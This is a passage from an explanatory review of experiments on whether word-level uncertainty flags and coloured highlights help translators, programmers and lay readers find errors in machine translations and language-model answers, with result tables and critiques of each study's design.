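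In a preliminary test, Sarti and colleagues compared several scores with the consensus of the three other professionals. Averaged over all levels of recall, the precision of dropout variance was 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, while that of plain log-probability was 0.10 and 0.09. That gap looks too large, because random scores should get a precision of roughly 0.15 to 0.20, the share of text that the consensus marked, and plain log-probability apparently did worse. The comparison may have ranked the most probable tokens as the most doubtful.

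### Did the flags find errors or provoke edits?

In the main experiment, precision is the share of flagged text that translators changed, and recall is the share of changed text that carried a flag. Both count characters. These figures can flatter the flags, because a translator may change a word only because it has a flag. To correct for this, Sarti and colleagues also laid each set of flags over the edits of the translators who had seen none. In the table, the "projected" columns give the results of this second comparison:

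| Flags | Precision | Projected precision | Recall | Projected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 22% | 35% |
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 45% | 55% |
| Italian, random | | 6% | | 18% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 36% | 31% |
| Dutch, detector | 24% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 53% | 40% |
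| Dutch, random | | 16% | | 19% |

By the projected figures, uncertainty flags were 1.8 times as precise as random flags in Italian and 1.4 times as precise in Dutch. The flags helped predict where translators would make changes, but translators who saw no flags left most of the marked text unchanged.

The projection roughly halved the precision of all three kinds of flag in Italian, which suggests that the flags caused many of the edits. But translators who saw uncertainty flags also changed about 11% of the unflagged text, compared with 4% for those who saw no flags. The flags may have made people more suspicious of the whole translation, or the three translators without flags may tend to edit less.

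The Dutch results went in the opposite direction. Translators who saw uncertainty flags changed about as much of the flagged text as those who saw no flags (20% and 22%), but less of the unflagged text (8% and 12%). The other two kinds of flag showed the same pattern. This resembles what Vertanen and Kristensson saw in dictated text, where people paid less attention to unmarked errors, but here too the group without flags had only three people.

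### Speed and remaining errors

No kind of flag made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the translator than on the condition. Everyone also corrected some later texts without flags. Compared with their speed on those texts, two thirds of the translators who had used flags were slower with them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a flag on a medical term leads to a slow check of terminology, while a flag on an awkward phrase leads to a quick fix. They also write that flags made the Italian translators faster, but the coefficients in their statistical model of editing time point towards longer times.

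Other professionals then marked the errors left in a random sample of 148 segments, most of them single sentences. These are average counts per translator:

| Condition | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| No flags | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Uncertainty flags | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| Detector flags | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
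| Consensus flags | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

Consensus flags did best in Italian, where translators who had them left fewer than half as many errors as those without flags. In Dutch, uncertainty flags did best, and translators with consensus flags left more errors than those without flags. In Italian, translators with uncertainty flags changed more than twice as much text as those without flags, yet left more than twice as many major errors. Each condition had only three translators per language, so differences between individuals could easily explain such reversals.

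### Planted and natural errors

Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors in the translations. They removed a negation, swapped numbers and replaced acronyms, for example. Here are the results for both languages together:

| Condition | Planted errors flagged | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | | 44% |
| Uncertainty flags | 100% | 60% |
| Detector flags | 62% | 60% |
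| Consensus flags | 65% | 63% |

Sarti and colleagues report that translators with flags corrected 16 to 20 percentage points more of the planted errors than translators without flags. The increase appeared with all three kinds of flag. This is the study's best evidence that flags helped, but it comes from 13 errors and six translators per condition.

Uncertainty flags marked every planted error in both languages, but that extra coverage did not lead to more corrections. In one biomedical abstract, "no significant differences" had become "significant differences". Half the translators without flags restored the negation, compared with a third of those with uncertainty flags, even though the flags marked the error. The flags covered 16% to 20% of the text, so a serious error was one of many marked places, and the flags did not show how serious each error was.

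The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well uncertainty would find a model's own mistakes, though the study did not test this. People inserted the errors before NLLB scored the text, so NLLB was scoring words it had not written. A model is likely to give such words low probabilities, and the altered networks' scores for them may well vary. When a model makes its own mistake, it chooses the wrong word because that word scored well, so the planted errors may include few with high probabilities.

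The scores did much worse on changes that translators made to the ordinary text. Projected recall for uncertainty flags was only 31% to 37%. Planting errors can't explain the whole gap, because many of the ordinary changes were matters of style, which are harder to predict than a reversed number.

A follow-up by the same team, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators*, tested more scores on the outputs of three translation systems. The figures are precision averaged over all levels of recall:

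| Score | Encyclopedia text | Mixed texts | Texts from the flag experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | | 0.26 |
| Detector, yes-or-no flags | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Detector, graded scores | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Here dropout variance was only slightly better than token probability, a far smaller gap than in the team's preliminary test. The team couldn't calculate it for the mixed texts because Aya, the language model that translated them, has no dropout. The method also requires several passes over each text, and it needs access to the model's internals, so reviewers can't use it with most commercial models.

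The trained detector did best when it gave graded scores, but the experiment with translators used its yes-or-no flags, which were no better than token probability on the same texts. Nobody has shown that translators would have done better with the graded scores.

### Would more accurate flags be enough?

The speech and code experiments suggest that accurate flags would help reviewers. In the trade-off formula for transcripts, flags help once they mark enough of the errors to make up for less careful reading of the unflagged text. Programmers worked faster with flags that closely matched an answer key than with flags based on token probabilities.

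Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, tried to find out how accurate flags for translators would have to be. Sixteen professional translators and one student corrected 32 sentences translated from English into German. Some flags came from a real detector with an F1 score of 63.5%. Others simulated better detectors by taking the correct labels and reversing some of them:

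| F1 score of the flags | Mean helpfulness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| 63.5% (real) | 1.5 |
| 75% (simulated) | 3.25 |
| 85% (simulated) | 7 |
| 95% (simulated) | 8 |

People also worked faster with the more accurate flags, and their translations came closer to a reference translation. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that flags start to help at an F1 score of about 80%.

The evidence for that threshold has two weaknesses. The experiment had no condition without flags, so it shows that accurate flags are better than inaccurate ones, but not whether either kind is better than none. The quality measure also favoured accurate flags. The simulated flags came from the dataset's labels, and the measure compared each translation with the dataset's reference translation, so a translator who followed the flags would tend to move towards that reference even where another wording was just as good. Shenoy and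 colleagues accept that people need to judge the translations too.

The consensus flags in QE4PE were meant to show the best a detector could do, but they did not make translators consistently faster. In a questionnaire, most translators said that flags, whatever their source, had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. Sarti and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy may not determine whether flags are useful.

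One explanation is that the consensus flags were much less accurate than an answer key. Without seeing any flags, programmers changed 47% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, while translators changed only 18% to 28% of the text that the consensus would have marked. One study counts tokens and the other characters, but the difference is large. Three professionals can agree on a change that a fourth considers unnecessary, whereas a program that fails its tests has to be changed.

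In the follow-up, Sarti and colleagues measured this disagreement by treating one editor's changes as flags for another's. The average F1 score was 0.41 and the best was 0.47. The 80% target comes from different data and may not be strictly comparable, but it is far higher than the scores professional editors reached when predicting each other's changes. The researchers also found that dropout variance tended to be higher on words that more of the editors had changed, so a graded display could at least show which words most editors would change.

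*Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, Imminent's preliminary report on the experiment, gives another explanation. The translations were already good and the translators experienced, so flags had less to add. Students or language learners might gain more. The report also says that translators generally rated uncertainty flags as more useful than consensus flags, which suggests that accuracy is not all that matters.

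Flags may also save translators little time, as with dictated text. Some translators said that after seeing the flags miss errors, they ignored them and checked every sentence. By contrast, most of Vasconcelos and colleagues' programmers ran out of time, so any shortcut to the bug could help them.

Finally, a flag doesn't show what is wrong. Programmers complained that they could not tell whether to delete the flagged code, add to it or rewrite the line, and one translator sometimes had to change the whole sentence around a flagged word. Sarti and colleagues suggest showing a proposed correction with each flag. Anaya González and colleagues tested something similar for code. This led to fewer security weaknesses, but participants took longer.

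The evidence on both sides is thin. The edit model's advantage over no flags was not quite significant. The disappointing consensus flags were tested on six translators, three of whom left far fewer errors than their colleagues without flags. Settling the question would take an experiment that compares flags of several accuracy levels with no flags, and has many more than three people in each group.

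## Experiments with people judging answers

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether coloured marks help readers decide when to believe a language model's answers. In one, colouring doubtful numbers doubled the share of people who made the right choice. In another, shading doubtful words made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right.

### Comparing cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to imagine running a delivery service. Participants had to pick the car in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people made five comparisons using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool's answers had no marks.

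On the first four comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The fifth included the Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the people using the tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. All 24 tool users who got accurate figures picked the right car, and all 27 who got wrong figures picked the wrong one without asking a further question to check. Participants still rated the tool and the search engine equally reliable.

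In the second experiment, 120 people made three comparisons with a similar tool, and only the colouring of the measurements varied. Spatharioti and colleagues went back to GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not return token probabilities. The tool coloured a measurement red if its token probability was 50% or less, and green if it was higher. It used only the whole-number token for measurements above 1 ("47" in "47.2") and the digits after the decimal point for those below 1 ("248" in "0.248").

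One group saw both colours, one saw only the red and one saw neither. Here are the results for the third comparison, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, along with the ratings people gave at the end:

| Colouring | Right choice | Queries per person | Rated reliability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |

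Both improvements in accuracy were statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people. The reported test statistics imply a gain of between 5 and 49 percentage points for red alone, and between 11 and 53 for red and green.

The colours worked by getting more people to check the answers. Without colours, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in a single query, and only two asked a useful follow-up question. All 19 were right on the second comparison and wrong on the third. In the two groups with colours, five of the 24 people who first asked for the whole comparison at once followed up on the second comparison, where the first answer was usually right. On the third, 15 of 31 did so, which means about half still didn't check.

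The result depends on how the researchers set up the third comparison. They gave GPT-3 the true measurements in a hidden prompt for every query except the first. The measurements in its answers to the first query were often wrong and had low probabilities, while those in later answers were mostly right and had high probabilities. Red therefore marked the errors and little else, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the true measurement. Colouring only the measurements also avoided false flags caused by choices of wording.

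The experiment shows what people do with good flags when a check takes one more query. It doesn't show how often token probabilities would flag a model's errors if nobody arranged for them to do so. In the first experiment, for example, the wrong figure for the 4Runner was a real one for the same car, its cargo space with the seats up. A model might well give that figure a high probability, and the tool would then colour it green.

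### Shaded words in medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, with answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were wrong. The participants had at least an undergraduate degree and did not work in medicine. They could open the sources listed under each answer or search the web.

The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. One showed no uncertainty, and one shaded the doubtful words red according to their token probabilities. The other two showed percentages that the model itself had stated, either for each step of its reasoning or for the whole answer. These are the estimates from the study's statistical models:

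| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| For each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Word shading significantly increased overall agreement with the model, but the other two displays did not. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The effect of the displays on agreement also did not depend significantly on whether the model was right.

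The table shows why more agreement did not change accuracy. Word shading raised agreement with right answers by 5.9 points and with wrong answers by 5.6 points. On yes-or-no questions, the first increase raises accuracy and the second lowers it. Because half the answers were wrong, the two effects almost cancelled out.

The shifts would not cancel if the model were more accurate. If nine in ten answers were right and the shifts stayed the same, the accuracy of people's final decisions would rise by almost 5 points (0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6). But people would reject only about 43% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% without shading. A company that measured only the accuracy of final decisions could conclude that shading had improved its reviewing, even though reviewers were catching fewer errors.

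Scores for steps or whole answers made people less confident in their own decisions, but word shading did not. People who saw scores for each step also opened a source on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these people used the display to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere.

### Marked advice on logic questions

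In another experiment, marks on doubtful words made people more cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to each answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

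One group of 98 people saw advice with tokens marked red if their probability was below 0.37 (a log-probability of −1) and pink if it was between 0.37 and 0.61 (a log-probability of −0.5). The researchers extended the marks to whole words and removed them from articles such as "the". Other groups saw the plain advice, the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

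On the logic questions, people who saw the marks were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice than those who saw plain advice. They also followed right advice somewhat less often, but not significantly so. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate. On the jars, the marks did not improve people's estimates and made people less willing to adopt good advice in full.

The fixed reminder did better on the logic questions. It was the only one of the three measures that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. The reminder was the same under every piece of advice, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. It may have helped by making people judge the advice more carefully. The marks on particular words did no better than this general warning.

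Token marks therefore seem able to make people more or less willing to accept an answer without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The direction may have differed because of when people saw the model's answer. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment had already chosen an answer when they saw the advice, so a red word gave them a reason to keep their own. In the medical experiment, people saw the model's answer before giving their own.

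### Whether a mark leads to the truth

A mark helps a reader correct an error only if it falls on the error, the reader checks, and the check reveals the right answer. If each happened half the time, marks would lead readers to correct one error in eight. Spatharioti and colleagues' set-up almost guaranteed that the marks fell on the errors and that a check would succeed, so the only real uncertainty was whether people would check. The colours clearly made them more likely to do so.

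In the medical experiment, the shading may often have missed the errors. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers by how well the scores identified mistakes, and they did not report how often the shading fell on a false statement. Some of the errors also look hard to catch with token probabilities. One answer began by stating that spironolactone is approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for treating acne. Apart from the choice between "is" and "is not", that statement mostly repeats the question, and the rest of the answer explains why the drug deserved its approval. Confidently false statements of this kind would get little shading.

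But better scores did not help in this experiment either. People who saw uncertainty scores for whole answers did not reject more of the wrong answers, although the scores separated right from wrong quite well. The scores were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the four right ones.

The difficulty of checking is a likely reason. In the car experiment, few people checked when they were shown no colours, although checking would usually have given them the right answer. In the medical experiment, many people checked without any prompting. Those shown no uncertainty opened a source on 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. But when the model was wrong, they gave the right answer only 48% of the time, about as often as by chance. Prompting people to check more can't help much if checking doesn't lead them to the right answer.

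Participants could check the spironolactone answer against the sources listed below it, one of which was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label use means prescribing a drug for something it isn't approved for, so the title contradicts the answer, but only readers who know the term would notice. To check the answer to another question, about which of two approvals a drug received first, participants had to find two dates. Some links under the answers were broken. One participant who described checking the answers carefully and felt very confident got half the questions wrong.

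### Unmarked text as approved text

Missed errors and failed checks would explain why word shading did no good, but not why it raised agreement with the model. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people about parts of an answer and so make the whole answer more acceptable. If a display shades a few words red, readers may take the other words as approved. People who corrected dictated text in which some words were underlined also found fewer of the unmarked errors, although that drop was not significant.

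This explanation is plausible but untested in the medical experiment, which did not compare false statements with and without shading. The participants' comments offer mixed evidence. Some described the shading as a guide to what needed checking, and one wanted to double-check answers with many red words. Others found the shading distracting and called it "visual noise".

It is also possible that any visible sign of care makes an answer more convincing. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested marks with the opposite meaning. It prompted models to highlight the facts in an answer that came from the question, so that readers could trace each one back. With these highlights, people judged an answer in 47 seconds on average, down from 62, and recognised right answers more often. But the highlights also tended to make people believe that wrong answers were right.

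Agreement with the model rose in both experiments, whether its answers were right or wrong, even though the marks indicated doubt in one experiment and support in the other. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the similarity suggests that readers may respond to the presence of marks as well as to their meaning.

One way to test whether people trust unmarked text too much is to leave some errors unmarked on purpose. Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues did this at the consulting firm Accenture (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). Business researchers at the firm wrote two summaries of company profiles, using as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. They had 70 hours and could consult any source.

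The highlights in this experiment imitated the output of a tool that would compare the draft with trusted sources. Algorithms and people produced them together, and they did not show token probabilities. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed things from the prompt that the draft had left out. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt or known sources. One group saw all three colours, one saw only orange and blue, and one saw none.

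| Highlights | Omissions found | Extra time, first summary | Extra time, second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | | |
| Orange and blue | 54% | not significant | not significant |
| Orange, blue and purple | 48% | 43% | 61% |

People without highlights missed more errors than those with them, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. Highlights helped most with omissions, which token probabilities cannot flag.

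The MIT Sloan Management Review article gives neither the number of participants nor a separate result for the errors without highlights. If the totals include those errors, any loss on them was smaller than the gain on the highlighted ones. The experiment suggests that good highlights can help overall, but it doesn't show whether people read the unmarked text less carefully. Between 60% and 80% of the text participants submitted was identical to ChatGPT's draft.

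Marking the parts that are probably right had no clear benefit. At Accenture, the group that also saw purple highlights took much longer than the group without highlights and found no more omissions than the group that saw only orange and blue. In the car experiment, adding green to red brought a gain of only 5 points on the misleading comparison, which could easily be due to chance in groups of that size. People who saw both colours were also significantly slower on the two easy comparisons than people who saw neither. Nearly all the green figures were correct, so the experiment could not show what happens when a display marks an error as probably right.

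### Why ratings are not detection

People nevertheless tend to like seeing everything coloured. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), IBM employees saw an answer containing errors next to a source text that they were to treat as correct. They first saw the answer as plain text, then in six designs that indicated how well each part matched the source. The designs coloured every part, coloured only the doubtful parts or added numbers, each with one version for phrases and one for shorter terms.

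The two experiments had 104 participants each. These are the average ratings out of 7, with the range across the six designs:

| | Trust, plain text | Trust, marked designs | Ease of checking, plain text | Ease of checking, marked designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 2.63 | 3.21 to 3.62 | 4.29 | 4.32 to 4.88 |
| Experiment 2 | 2.75 | 2.94 to 3.67 | 4.81 | 3.57 to 5.03 |

Trust rose significantly for all six designs in the first experiment and for five in the second. Three designs were rated significantly easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but none were in the second, and two were rated significantly harder. Do and colleagues suggest that the longer answers in the second experiment had too many marked terms. In both experiments, participants most preferred the design that coloured every phrase.

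These ratings don't measure whether anyone found more errors, because the task did not include finding them. In the first experiment, about half of the answer was wrong and the text was the same in every design, yet people trusted the system more once it had colours. That can be reasonable, because a system that marks its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, even if its answers are just as bad. But a person can trust a system more and still overlook an important error. People also always saw the plain version first, so they had already compared the answer with the source before they rated how easy the marked versions were to check.

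An exploratory analysis, the closest the study comes to measuring detection, split people by how accurate they had thought the plain answer was. Those who had thought it accurate, and so had probably missed errors, trusted the system less after seeing the marks, while those who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more. Do and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the marks brought people's trust closer to the level the system warranted. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate. People who start with unusually high or low ratings also tend to give more average ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

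The scores behind the marks were also more accurate than a real tool's would probably be. The researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment and, in the second, calculated them from the similarity between each part of the answer and a correct version. A display based on token probabilities would leave some false statements unmarked and colour some true ones red, and people might rate it quite differently.

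Experiments that measured both ratings and performance show that the two can be largely unrelated. In the car experiment, the colours doubled accuracy without significantly changing how reliable people thought the tool was. At Accenture, highlights helped people find errors and omissions but had no significant effect on their trust in language models. In the medical experiment, word shading led people to agree with the model more often, but they did not report significantly more confidence in its answers.

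### Reviewers with expert knowledge

In these experiments, only the Accenture researchers did tasks from their own profession. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, and Do and colleagues chose topics or provided sources that did not require expertise. A brief search found no experiments from 2026 in which clinicians reviewed answers with uncertainty marks.

Experts could respond differently from the people in these studies. A pharmacist would know what "off-label" means, so marking the claim about spironolactone would probably be enough for them to spot the error. But they might also notice the error without the mark, in which case marking it would help little.
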